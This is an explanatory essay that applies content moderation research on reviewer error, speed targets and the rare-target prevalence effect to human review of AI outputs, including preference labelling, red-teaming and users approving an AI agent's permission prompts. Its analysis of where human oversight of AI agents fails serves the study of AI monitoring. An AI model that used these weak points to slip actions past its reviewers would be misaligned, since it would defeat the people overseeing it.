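# What Content Moderation Research Predicts About Human Review of AI Outputs at Scale

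## What do content moderators do, and who does similar work on AI outputs?

Content moderators decide which posts stay on an online platform and which are removed. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter began moderating soon after they launched in the mid-2000s, with a few employees who handled complaints. By 2020, tens of thousands of people did this work for a living. Companies that build AI models now depend on similar work. They pay people to compare a model's answers, correct them or provoke bad ones. They also ask users to approve the actions of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer.

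Content moderators judge users' posts against a platform's rules, and raters score or compare an AI model's outputs. Both are reviewers who judge items one after another, often fast and usually by rules someone else wrote. Researchers have studied moderators for more than a decade, while large-scale AI review is only a few years old, so the older research is a natural source of predictions about AI review, provided the jobs are alike.

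### One post, from report to appeal

Suppose someone in Manila writes a comment in Tagalog that contains an ethnic slur. The platform publishes the comment immediately because there are too many posts to check each one first. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, called this "publish-then-filter". The comment stays visible until software or another user flags it.

Software checks a comment first. *How review teams work*, a page that Facebook's parent company, Meta, updated in November 2024, describes AI tools that remove many violations before anyone sees them, and people who review what the tools miss or cannot settle. Passing a case from an automated check to a person is called escalation. Slurs are a typical example, since the same word can be an attack from one speaker and an expression of pride from another. Comments also reach moderators through user complaints. The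 user picks a category from a menu, and the moderator sees that category but not the anger or explanation behind it. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report from New York University's business school, put the number of items that users and software flagged on Facebook at more than three million a day.

The flagged comment then joins a queue. *Hard Questions* (Silver, 2018), Facebook's own account of the process, says that the system routes reports by language or type of violation. A Tagalog comment goes to a Tagalog speaker, in another time zone if it is night in Manila, while a nude photograph can go to any moderator. Within the queue, Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how quickly they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Before the company adopted this ranking, moderators spent most of their time on user reports, many of them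 about trivial or plainly harmless posts. The ranking therefore affects the share of bad posts among those a moderator reviews.

Written rules define what moderators should remove. Dave Willner, who joined Facebook's moderation team in its early days, worked from a single page. "We were supposed to delete things like Hitler and naked people," Willner told Barrett. He later wrote a 15,000-word replacement, with rules meant to be concrete enough for people without legal training to apply consistently. Platforms also kept more detailed internal rules secret, partly to prevent users from posting content that only just complied. In *Commercial Content Moderation*, information scholar Sarah Roberts (2016) quoted a moderator at a large Silicon Valley firm who repeatedly argued against a rule that did not treat blackface as hate speech by default. The policy team listened but never changed the rule,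 and the moderator had to leave such videos up.

A decision like the one on the Tagalog comment typically takes 10 to 30 seconds, according to Spence and DeMarco (2025) in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. At that pace, an eight-hour shift with no pauses would hold between 960 and 2,880 decisions. Silver denied that Facebook set a quota, but Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) noted in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* that moderators elsewhere have complained of targets for speed and accuracy. The moderator may see the surrounding comments or only the text itself, and then leaves the comment up, removes it or refers it to a specialist.

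Companies check moderators' decisions after they are made. Facebook audited a sample every week, and audited the auditors too. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes a second method, in which managers add test items with known answers to the ordinary queue. This works only if moderators cannot tell the test items from real ones. Appeals are a third check. Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) promised that users whose posts were removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence could request another review, which a person would carry out, typically within 24 hours. Such appeals expose wrongful removals but do little to uncover posts that should have come down but stayed up, and the people who appeal are not a random sample of those affected.

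Meta also trains its software on every moderator decision, so each decision determines what happens to one post and slightly changes how the software handles later ones.

### How outside firms came to employ most moderators

Accounts differ on how many people moderated Facebook in 2009. Willner remembered a team of 12, while Gillespie wrote that 150 of the company's 850 employees handled moderation. They may well have counted different groups, perhaps a core team and everyone who answered complaints. Facebook still moderated in-house, and its moderators resembled the users they judged, who were mostly American students and recent graduates.

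By 2010 Facebook had more reports than its staff could handle, so it turned to contractors. Willner attributed the choice to cost and flexibility, and it apparently caused little debate inside the company. According to Barrett, Facebook had about 1,000 moderators for a billion users in 2013, 4,500 moderators in 2016 and 15,000 in 2020. The overwhelming majority of the 15,000 worked for vendors that also run call centres and billing departments, in places such as the Philippines, India, Ireland and Kenya. Facebook would not give Barrett the exact share. Steiger and colleagues cited an estimate of 100,000 paid moderators across all platforms.

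Roberts was the first scholar to study content moderators closely. In the doctoral dissertation *Behind the Screen*, Roberts (2014) called the paid screening of what users post "commercial content moderation". Roberts found the work scattered across tech company offices, vendors and online piecework sites, almost always secret and badly paid. Roberts argued in an interview with Barrett that outsourcing gives platforms "plausible deniability" because the people who do this essential job are not technically their employees.

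Gillespie was more interested in how a platform's size affects judgement. In a small forum, the moderator knows the regulars, and members can debate hard cases. On a platform with a billion users, the policy team has to turn its principles into instructions that a contractor can apply in seconds, and meaning gets lost in the process. Some decisions that look hypocritical from outside may come from that loss rather than from anyone's bad judgement.

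The human share of the work is shrinking. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for certain formats by the end of the year. In November, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the remaining teams as half or two-thirds of their former size.

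### Four kinds of AI review

In preference labelling, a rater reads a prompt and two answers from a model and picks the better answer, a choice called a preference label. As with moderation, much of this work goes through intermediaries. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage from one of its technical reports reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues company policies. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, or roughly 2,700 each, according to figures from the company's own risk report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with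 the model as well as rate fixed answers.

It is less clear how long raters get for each task. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Among workers who were given estimated completion times for some tasks, more than half said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The survey covered many kinds of data work, so it gives no figure in seconds to compare with the moderator's 10 to 30.

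Developers use preference labels to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second model, the reward model, on a large number of labels to predict which answers people prefer. The main model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of the answers they influence. One careless label has little effect, but a bias that many raters share, such as favoring long answers, can affect everything the model writes.

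Raters also score single answers for accuracy or safety, rewrite poor ones, or write good ones from scratch, and their scores and text can then be used to train the model. They have rulebooks too. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet that listed more than 120 websites that workers at the vendor Surge AI could use when writing prompts and answers for Claude, and more than 50 that they had to avoid. Some of this work also comes with time estimates. In the survey of American data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

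Red-teamers, unlike moderators, have to produce the bad material themselves. They try to make a model give harmful output to find its faults, and developers use the results to strengthen the model's safeguards. Faults they miss may stay in the product. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes who takes part. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic, in an early project, hired several hundred untrained online workers, who both provoked the model and judged how harmful its replies were. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked several companies' models at a hacking conference in 2023. Red-teamers write their own prompts and can try again after each reply, so their pace probably depends more on the length of a session than on a queue.

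Red teamers see material similar to what moderators see, such as graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, child abuse and self-harm. Gillespie and colleagues explicitly compare red teaming with moderation. Platforms first relied on their own engineers, who recognised some harms and overlooked others, and then moved the work to cheaper contractors. Gillespie and colleagues say AI developers are going the same way. Their essay draws on history and their earlier research on related work but has no new data on red teams, so it gives reasons to expect similar problems without measuring them.

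The fourth job, approving an agent's actions, belongs to the agent's own user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally showed the user a permission prompt by default before running a command or changing a file. The user, typically a developer in the middle of a project, sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it. There is no time limit, but the agent waits for an answer. A mistaken approval takes effect immediately, and no appeal can reverse damage such as a deleted database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of them. That rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on its individual and team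 plans, which leaves people with fewer prompts to answer.

### Counting mistakes and disagreement

We can compare these jobs on four measures. In a made-up example, reviewers A and B each judge the same 100 items, 10 of which are actually bad.

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable items | 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 90 |
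| All items | 8 | 6 | 4 | 82 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, here 10%. A miss is a bad item that the reviewer lets through. Reviewer A misses 2 of the 10 bad items, a miss rate of 20%, and Reviewer B misses 3. A false alarm is an acceptable item that the reviewer flags as bad. Reviewer A has 6 false alarms among the 90 acceptable items, and Reviewer B has 5.

The base rate changes what such figures mean. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right about 90 of these 100 items, so a useless reviewer can have a high accuracy score. The base rate also affects how far anyone can trust a flag. Of the 14 items A flagged, 8 were bad. If only 1 item in 100 were bad and A's error rates stayed the same, A would raise about 7 false alarms for every bad item, whether or not A caught it.

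Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. A and B gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 items. A flags 14% of items and B flags 12%, and two people who flagged at random at those rates would agree 77.4% of the time, largely because both would pass most items. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (90 − 77.4) / (100 − 77.4), or about 0.56. A value of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.

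Misses and false alarms can be counted only if someone knows the right answer. In moderation, that person is usually a policy expert or an auditor, who can also be wrong. A preference label may have no right answer, and then agreement between raters is often the best measure available.

Research on moderators has produced four findings that might carry over to AI review. First, trained moderators with written rules still make many mistakes. Second, their attention fades during long stretches of work, and they miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare, which is a particular worry for people answering permission prompts. Third, reviewers who apply the same rules to the same item often disagree, and in preference labelling that disagreement directly enters the reward model's training data. Fourth, repeated exposure to disturbing material harms some moderators' mental health,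 and red-teamers and safety raters see much of the same material.

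## How accurate are human reviewers?

Platforms usually measure a moderator's accuracy by auditing past decisions. Another moderator or a separate quality team judges a sample of the same posts afresh, and the score is the share of verdicts that match. The score is therefore only as reliable as the second verdicts. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published under European Union law, describes audits of random samples of decisions by software and by moderators. Meta measures both against "our expectations for policy enforcement", so a decision counts as correct if it matches the company's reading of its own rules. The moderator in Roberts's research who had to leave blackface videos up would have been marked correct for doing so.

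Even people who know the rules well disagree about some posts. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes a 2023 news video of a Pakistani politician who told parliament that public officials, himself included, should hang for their part in a political crisis. Facebook's software flagged the video 45 times. Two moderators reviewed it, and only one found incitement to violence. Policy experts then decided that the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's hardest cases, agreed. An audit would mark the moderator who found incitement as wrong and the other as correct, although both applied the same policy to the same speech.

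Companies also differ in what they count as an error. Besides misses and false alarms, TSPA lists decisions where the moderator was right to act but chose the wrong rule or penalty, and correct decisions that led to the wrong outcome because of a technical fault. Many companies sample more heavily from areas that worry them, so the raw share of errors in an audit may not match the share across the platform.

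Labelling standards can change even within one company. Meta estimates how common bad posts are by having people label samples. In late 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new workflows, which had changed how people labelled the samples. Meta has since begun using AI to help with these estimates.

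### The one-in-ten figures

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company's review teams decided wrongly in more than one of every ten cases, depending on the type of content. Barrett applied that rate to the three million items flagged each day and estimated 300,000 mistakes a day.

Later numbers from Meta are similar. In January 2025, when Meta announced looser rules on speech, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. The rate held steady in the following quarter, apart from a short period when a software bug more than doubled the number of false alarms.

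The 2018 and 2025 figures measure different things. Zuckerberg's 2018 figure was about human reviewers. The 2025 figures combine decisions by people and software, and they cover only removals, so they leave out violating posts that were missed. Software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. If the worldwide share is similar, Meta's recent "one in ten" figure mostly reflects removals by software.

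Meta also pointed out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That share is small mainly because the company leaves more than 99% of posts alone, so it would stay below 1% even if every removal were a mistake.

### Human errors and automated errors

The European Commission says platforms' EU reports should include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The law does not require the same for human moderators, which helps explain why recent figures for them are hard to find.

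Meta reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. For Facebook and Instagram together, the rate was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. All 24 languages were above the overall rate, probably because that rate also covers other automated actions, such as those against advertisements. Meta calls the measure approximate because it reverses some actions for reasons other than error and leaves some errors in place.

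The same report gives the automated share of removals and the number of posts Meta restored after complaints, which allows a rough comparison of human reviewers with software. The percentages below come from those figures for Facebook in the EU.

| Reason for removal | Share removed by software | Posts restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
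| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Meta restored fewer posts where people made most of the removals, but the table is at best weak evidence that moderators made fewer mistakes. Bullying is a matter of judgement, so a second reviewer may be slow to overrule the first, whereas a harmless link is easy to recognise. Some of the restored posts also came from complaints that users had filed in an earlier period.

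A large share of appeals succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, blogger Maynard's tally of the platforms' own filings, reports that they reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million appealed decisions in the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

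TikTok's 46% reversal rate covers only the decisions users appealed, so it can be true alongside the company's claim, reported by Social Media Today, that 97.6% of its automated decisions in that half-year proved correct. If users contest 5 of every 100 removals and TikTok reverses 46% of those, it reverses 2.3 of the 100. Contested removals are not a random sample, so we can't tell from the appeals how many of the other 95 were wrong.

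Meta reverses its decisions less often when users complain about posts it left up. Facebook users in the EU made 1.9 million of these complaints in the first half of 2025, and Meta took the post down in about 10% of them, compared with a restoration rate of 35% for complaints about removals. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, covers nearly 3,000 disputes, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, in which its staff could examine the content between April 2025 and March 2026. They disagreed with the platform in 52% of removals and in 63% of cases where it had left a post up. For reported hate speech the figure was 70%. Users and campaigning organisations chose which cases to send, so the 63% is not a miss rate, but it suggests that misses are a bigger problem than Meta's own handling of complaints implies.

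Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided in late 2025, but many of those losses were probably defaults. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of all decisions went to the user because the platform had not supplied the content.

None of these appeal figures separates decisions by people from decisions by software, and the underlying data are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems of consistency and completeness in the first standardised EU reports from all eight large platforms it examined. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that X, Facebook and Instagram had described much of their moderation as fully automated in one set of filings and as not fully automated in another.

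### People and AI on the same posts

Comparing people with AI is easier when both judge the same items. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared them on ten uncivil comments from the American news portal AOL. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, had already processed the comments. Its AI system either published each one, subject to a later check, or held it for approval, and a professional moderator then made the final decision. OpenWeb later asked its registered users by email to judge the same comments as unpaid volunteers. The 863 who took part made 8,588 decisions. OpenWeb designed and ran the survey, and Barnoy analysed the data independently.

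The AI and the professionals agreed on only six of the ten comments. They differed on both examples of hate speech and agreed on both personal attacks. Users sided with the AI in 65% of their decisions and with the professionals in 54%.

That gap is weaker evidence about judgement than it seems, because chance accounts for about six of the ten points. Users wanted to keep 66% of the comments, while the AI published 70% and the professionals 50%. At those rates, chance alone would produce 56% agreement between users and the AI and 50% between users and professionals. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was very low for both pairs, at 0.19 and 0.09 respectively. The users also saw only the text of each comment, without the headline or surrounding conversation.

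The ten comments have no established correct answers, so the study cannot show whether users or the professionals were more accurate. Barnoy argues that professionals should not serve as the standard, because they follow a company's policies and its tolerance for risk. In a third of their decisions to keep a comment, users explained that it was toxic, but not toxic enough to remove. Those users disagreed with the professionals about how toxic a comment must be before it is removed, though they may have interpreted the comment the same way.

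*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025) tested professional reviewers and several AI models on videos, scoring them against reference labels. The task was brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content that would embarrass the advertiser. The reviewers were more accurate than any of the models but cost far more. Professional reviewers had also supplied the reference labels, which may have tilted the test in favor of people, and AI models have improved a great deal since. By the end of 2025, Meta was reporting that the newest language models were better than its existing software and its human review at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. Meta gave no error rates for that test, and whether an account impersonates a celebrity is a narrower question than whether a joke is hateful.

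### Accuracy when almost everything is acceptable

A low base rate of bad content inflates accuracy scores, and it is a bigger problem for AI outputs than for most moderation queues. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs and 0.1% of them are bad. Reviewers who check all of them, catch 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 2% of the rest would flag 20,780 outputs, of which only 800 are bad.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
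|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable outputs | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All outputs | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewers catch 800 of the 1,000 bad outputs and miss 200. They also flag 19,980 acceptable outputs, so under 4% of their 20,780 flags are correct. Their accuracy is still 98% because they correctly pass 979,020 acceptable outputs, but approving all one million outputs unread would give an accuracy of 99.9%.

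The share of bad items that reviewers catch and the share of their flags that are correct are both more useful measures than accuracy. In the example, for even 50% of flags to be correct, reviewers would have to cut their false alarm rate 25-fold, from 2% to 0.08%.

Meta gets nine removals in ten right, even though bad posts are about as rare on its platforms as in this example. It estimated the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at around 0.15% at the end of 2025. Its removals are more accurate partly because complaints and software fill moderators' queues with suspicious posts. If the same reviewers, with the same error rates, had a queue of 1,000 items of which 300 were bad, they would catch 240 and raise 14 false alarms, so 94% of their flags would be right. Their overall accuracy would fall to 93%, because the 60 bad items they missed would be a larger share of the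 queue.

So a platform's error figures cannot be applied directly to AI review. A safety rater who sees only answers that software has already flagged as suspicious is in much the same position as a moderator. A developer answering an AI agent's permission prompts is closer to the first example, where most items are harmless and bad ones are rare. Even that example is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of bad items when they rarely see one, and research on attention gives reasons to doubt this.

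### What speed targets do to decisions

The error rates in such calculations also depend on how much time reviewers have for each item. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) examines how moderators in India make decisions, based on in-depth interviews with 16 of them and on watching moderators work over shared screens. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) gives the usual load as around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds with no breaks. Moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate, which would allow 75 mistakes a shift.

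Moderators coped with the pressure by choosing quick work. One woman who moderated audio for an Indian platform could end a live stream or remove a post in two steps, but reducing a post's visibility took four, so she skipped the items that needed it. As a result, impersonations and similar posts often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators were more likely to remove a post outright when reducing its visibility would have taken longer. The same pressure therefore led to both delayed action and overly harsh penalties. An audit of completed decisions would catch the harsh penalties but could easily miss the delays, because skipping a post leaves no decision to check.

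Another moderator worked with software that highlighted suspect words in yellow, and her supervisor had told her to leave none of them on a profile. The researchers watched her delete the words without considering the context. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), the team's summary of the study, also describes moderators reducing long guidelines to a short private list of obvious violations. A platform would presumably record her deletions as human decisions, though the software had in effect made them, which makes human and automated error even harder to tell apart.

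Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these shortcuts are, and the study did not measure error rates. Low pay, limited training and insecure contracts may have contributed as much as time pressure did. Similar time pressure exists elsewhere. *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Altiorem's summary of another organisation's report, cites workers in Colombia and Kenya who had 7 to 12 seconds per case and handled 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. At 12 seconds each, 1,000 cases take only three hours and 20 minutes, so the two figures leave much of a normal shift unexplained.

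A fixed time target for every item is least suited to the items that need the most thought. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. People took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, because the slur couldn't settle the question. Six AI models also reasoned at greater length over these pairs. Davidson measured time but not accuracy, since the pairs had no right answer. But a moderator with 19 seconds for every item must either rush other items to make time for the hard ones or judge the hard ones without the extra time.

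People who do data work for AI companies describe the same pressure. The advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on union members, then distributed the survey through social media and worker networks. They also interviewed 15 of the respondents. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a union's survey, so the percentages may overstate how widespread the problems are.

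Estimated task times applied to 69% of the respondents. More than 60% said they skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If workers skip the hard items, the ratings that reach the developer will over-represent easy ones. One worker described having to reach 97% accuracy with instructions that did not cover the range of AI answers in the queue. Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear.

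Pay often stopped when the estimated time ran out. A worker at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, when the video could be three hours long. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. A former worker on the platform Outlier described red-teaming tasks in which workers had up to two hours to get a bad answer from the model and earned nothing if they failed. Under those terms, a red-teamer who is running out of time has a financial reason to report a doubtful failure as a real one rather than report that the model produced no bad answers.

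## What happens to attention when bad items are rare and shifts are long?

A moderator may miss a death threat late in the day because they are tired, or because the queue has held so few threats that they have stopped expecting one. Time on task (how long someone has been working) and rarity (how seldom a bad item turns up) are separate causes, though both are easily called "fatigue". The two can occur together, as when a moderator nears the end of a queue ranked by likely harm, like Meta's, and may be both more tired and less likely to meet a bad post. A break might help with the tiredness, but it would not make bad posts more common.

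Psychologists know much more about rarity than about long shifts, and most of what they know comes from people looking at pictures.

### Rare targets

In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The images imitated the overlapping shapes in X-rays of luggage and of the body, according to Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, an increase known as the prevalence effect.

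Volunteers with nothing at stake might have missed rare items because they stopped trying. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists at their normal work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of which were cancers, in a session of about three hours and missed 12%. The 15 cancers missed during screening were detectable, since at least one of the six found each of them in the later session and all six found seven of them.

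The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, because the six radiologists knew that the later session was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that working with real patients should, if anything, have made radiologists more careful in the clinic. That is reasonable, though a working day may also bring interruptions that a test session does not. A cleaner experiment was impractical because radiologists would have noticed at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% would have needed thousands of normal mammograms.

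Newly trained airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test with five sets of X-rayed bags, only the fourth of which contained many weapons. Screeners detected a larger share of the weapons in that set. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also received feedback on their accuracy during that set. Rarity may therefore not explain the whole difference.

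A particular kind of bad item can be far rarer than bad items in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The result still suggests that raters could miss rare kinds of harm in a filtered queue, even when bad items in general are common. For example, 30% of the items in a safety rater's queue could be bad, mostly insults, while usable instructions for a weapon appear once a month.

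### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

Researchers have proposed that people may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and that they may want stronger evidence before judging an item bad. These two mechanisms can work together.

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that as targets became rarer, people answered "nothing here" faster and became less willing to report a target. The time they took to report a target that was present did not change. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a T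 in only 10% of the displays. Students who searched longer before giving up were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). However, early stopping may not explain every case. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects this explanation for displays in which the items move.

Signal detection theory represents a reviewer's impression of how bad an item is as a number. Bad items score higher on average, but the scores vary, so some acceptable items look worse than some bad ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average scores of bad and acceptable items, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two apart. The threshold (c) is the score above which the reviewer flags an item, measured from the midpoint between the averages. Demanding stronger evidence means raising c, which reduces false alarms and increases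 misses even though d′ stays the same.

If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, two formulas give the results, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x:

- share of bad items caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- share of acceptable items flagged = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A reviewer maximizes accuracy by flagging an item only when it is more likely to be bad than acceptable. With a base rate of p, the threshold is c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′. The table applies this to a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

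| Base rate | Most accurate threshold (c) | Bad items caught | Acceptable items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

A d′ of 2 is plausible for reading text. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people sorting emails missed 25.3% of phishing messages and flagged 11.2% of legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9.

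If 100 of 10,000 items are bad, the accuracy-maximising reviewer catches about 10 of them and raises 5 false alarms. That makes 95 mistakes, an accuracy of just over 99%. A colleague with equally good judgement who keeps the threshold at 0 catches 84 bad items but raises 1,571 false alarms, for an accuracy of 84%. Under a 95% accuracy target, like the one the Indian moderators faced, the first reviewer passes despite missing nine in ten bad items, while the colleague fails. Rewarding overall accuracy therefore rewards reviewers for missing bad items whenever those items are rare.

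If the employer considers one miss as bad as k false alarms, the best threshold becomes c = (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k) / d′. At a 1% base rate, the threshold returns to 0 only if k is 99. Reviewers would then raise about 19 false alarms for every bad item they caught.

Real reviewers don't move their thresholds nearly as far as the formula recommends. The radiologists still caught 70% of cancers at a 1% base rate, presumably because they cared more about missing a cancer than about their accuracy score. A stricter threshold also doesn't fully account for their results. Their false alarm rate was 27% in the test session and 20% in the clinic, but it should have fallen to about 10% if only the threshold had moved. The discrepancy may be chance, since there were just 50 healthy cases, but we would also expect it if the radiologists had searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

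Across the wider literature, rare targets mainly affect people's thresholds. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one where roughly half the trials had a target. Rarity made thresholds stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, and did not reliably change sensitivity. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true average may be lower than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible results lacked the data needed to include them. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2% to 5% of trials had a target, so the analysis provides little evidence about base rates of one in a thousand.

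### When rarity makes people flag more

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that "no" was correct, so people learn to keep saying no. Laboratory experiments often include such feedback but most workplaces don't, so the problem may be smaller at work than in the experiments.

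Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from clearly purple to clearly blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped without warning from 50% to 10%. People who got no feedback began to call purplish dots blue, while those who got feedback became stricter about what counted as blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "no" more often, and compensate by saying "yes" to borderline cases, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

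In a 2018 study cited by Lyu and colleagues, people judging whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical also widened the category as unethical proposals became rarer. This result is the most relevant to content moderation because the task is much more like applying a hate speech policy than looking for a knife in a suitcase is. Moderators get feedback from audits, but only on a sample of decisions and usually after a delay. If hate speech became rare on a platform, they might start to remove remarks they once left up. This would lead to more false alarms and fewer misses, the reverse of what the luggage experiments predict.

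The evidence is mixed on whether feedback causes misses and its absence causes false alarms. Radiologists get only partial feedback in the clinic, as Wolfe points out, yet they still missed more cancers there. In road-hazard experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, withholding feedback removed the usual prevalence effect without making people clearly overcautious. In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, which used shapes, people who had first worked with feedback stayed strict after it stopped. Reviewers trained with feedback on mostly harmless examples could carry the same habit into their real work.

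Some AI review resembles the feedback condition. A developer who approves an agent's permission prompt usually sees the command run without trouble, which seems to confirm that approving was right. People who label rare items for AI training also show the ordinary effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), their individual miss rates fell as the targets became more common.

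### Hours and weeks on the task

No one seems to have published a measurement of how moderators' accuracy changes over a shift. Platforms could probably produce one by sorting their audit results by time of day.

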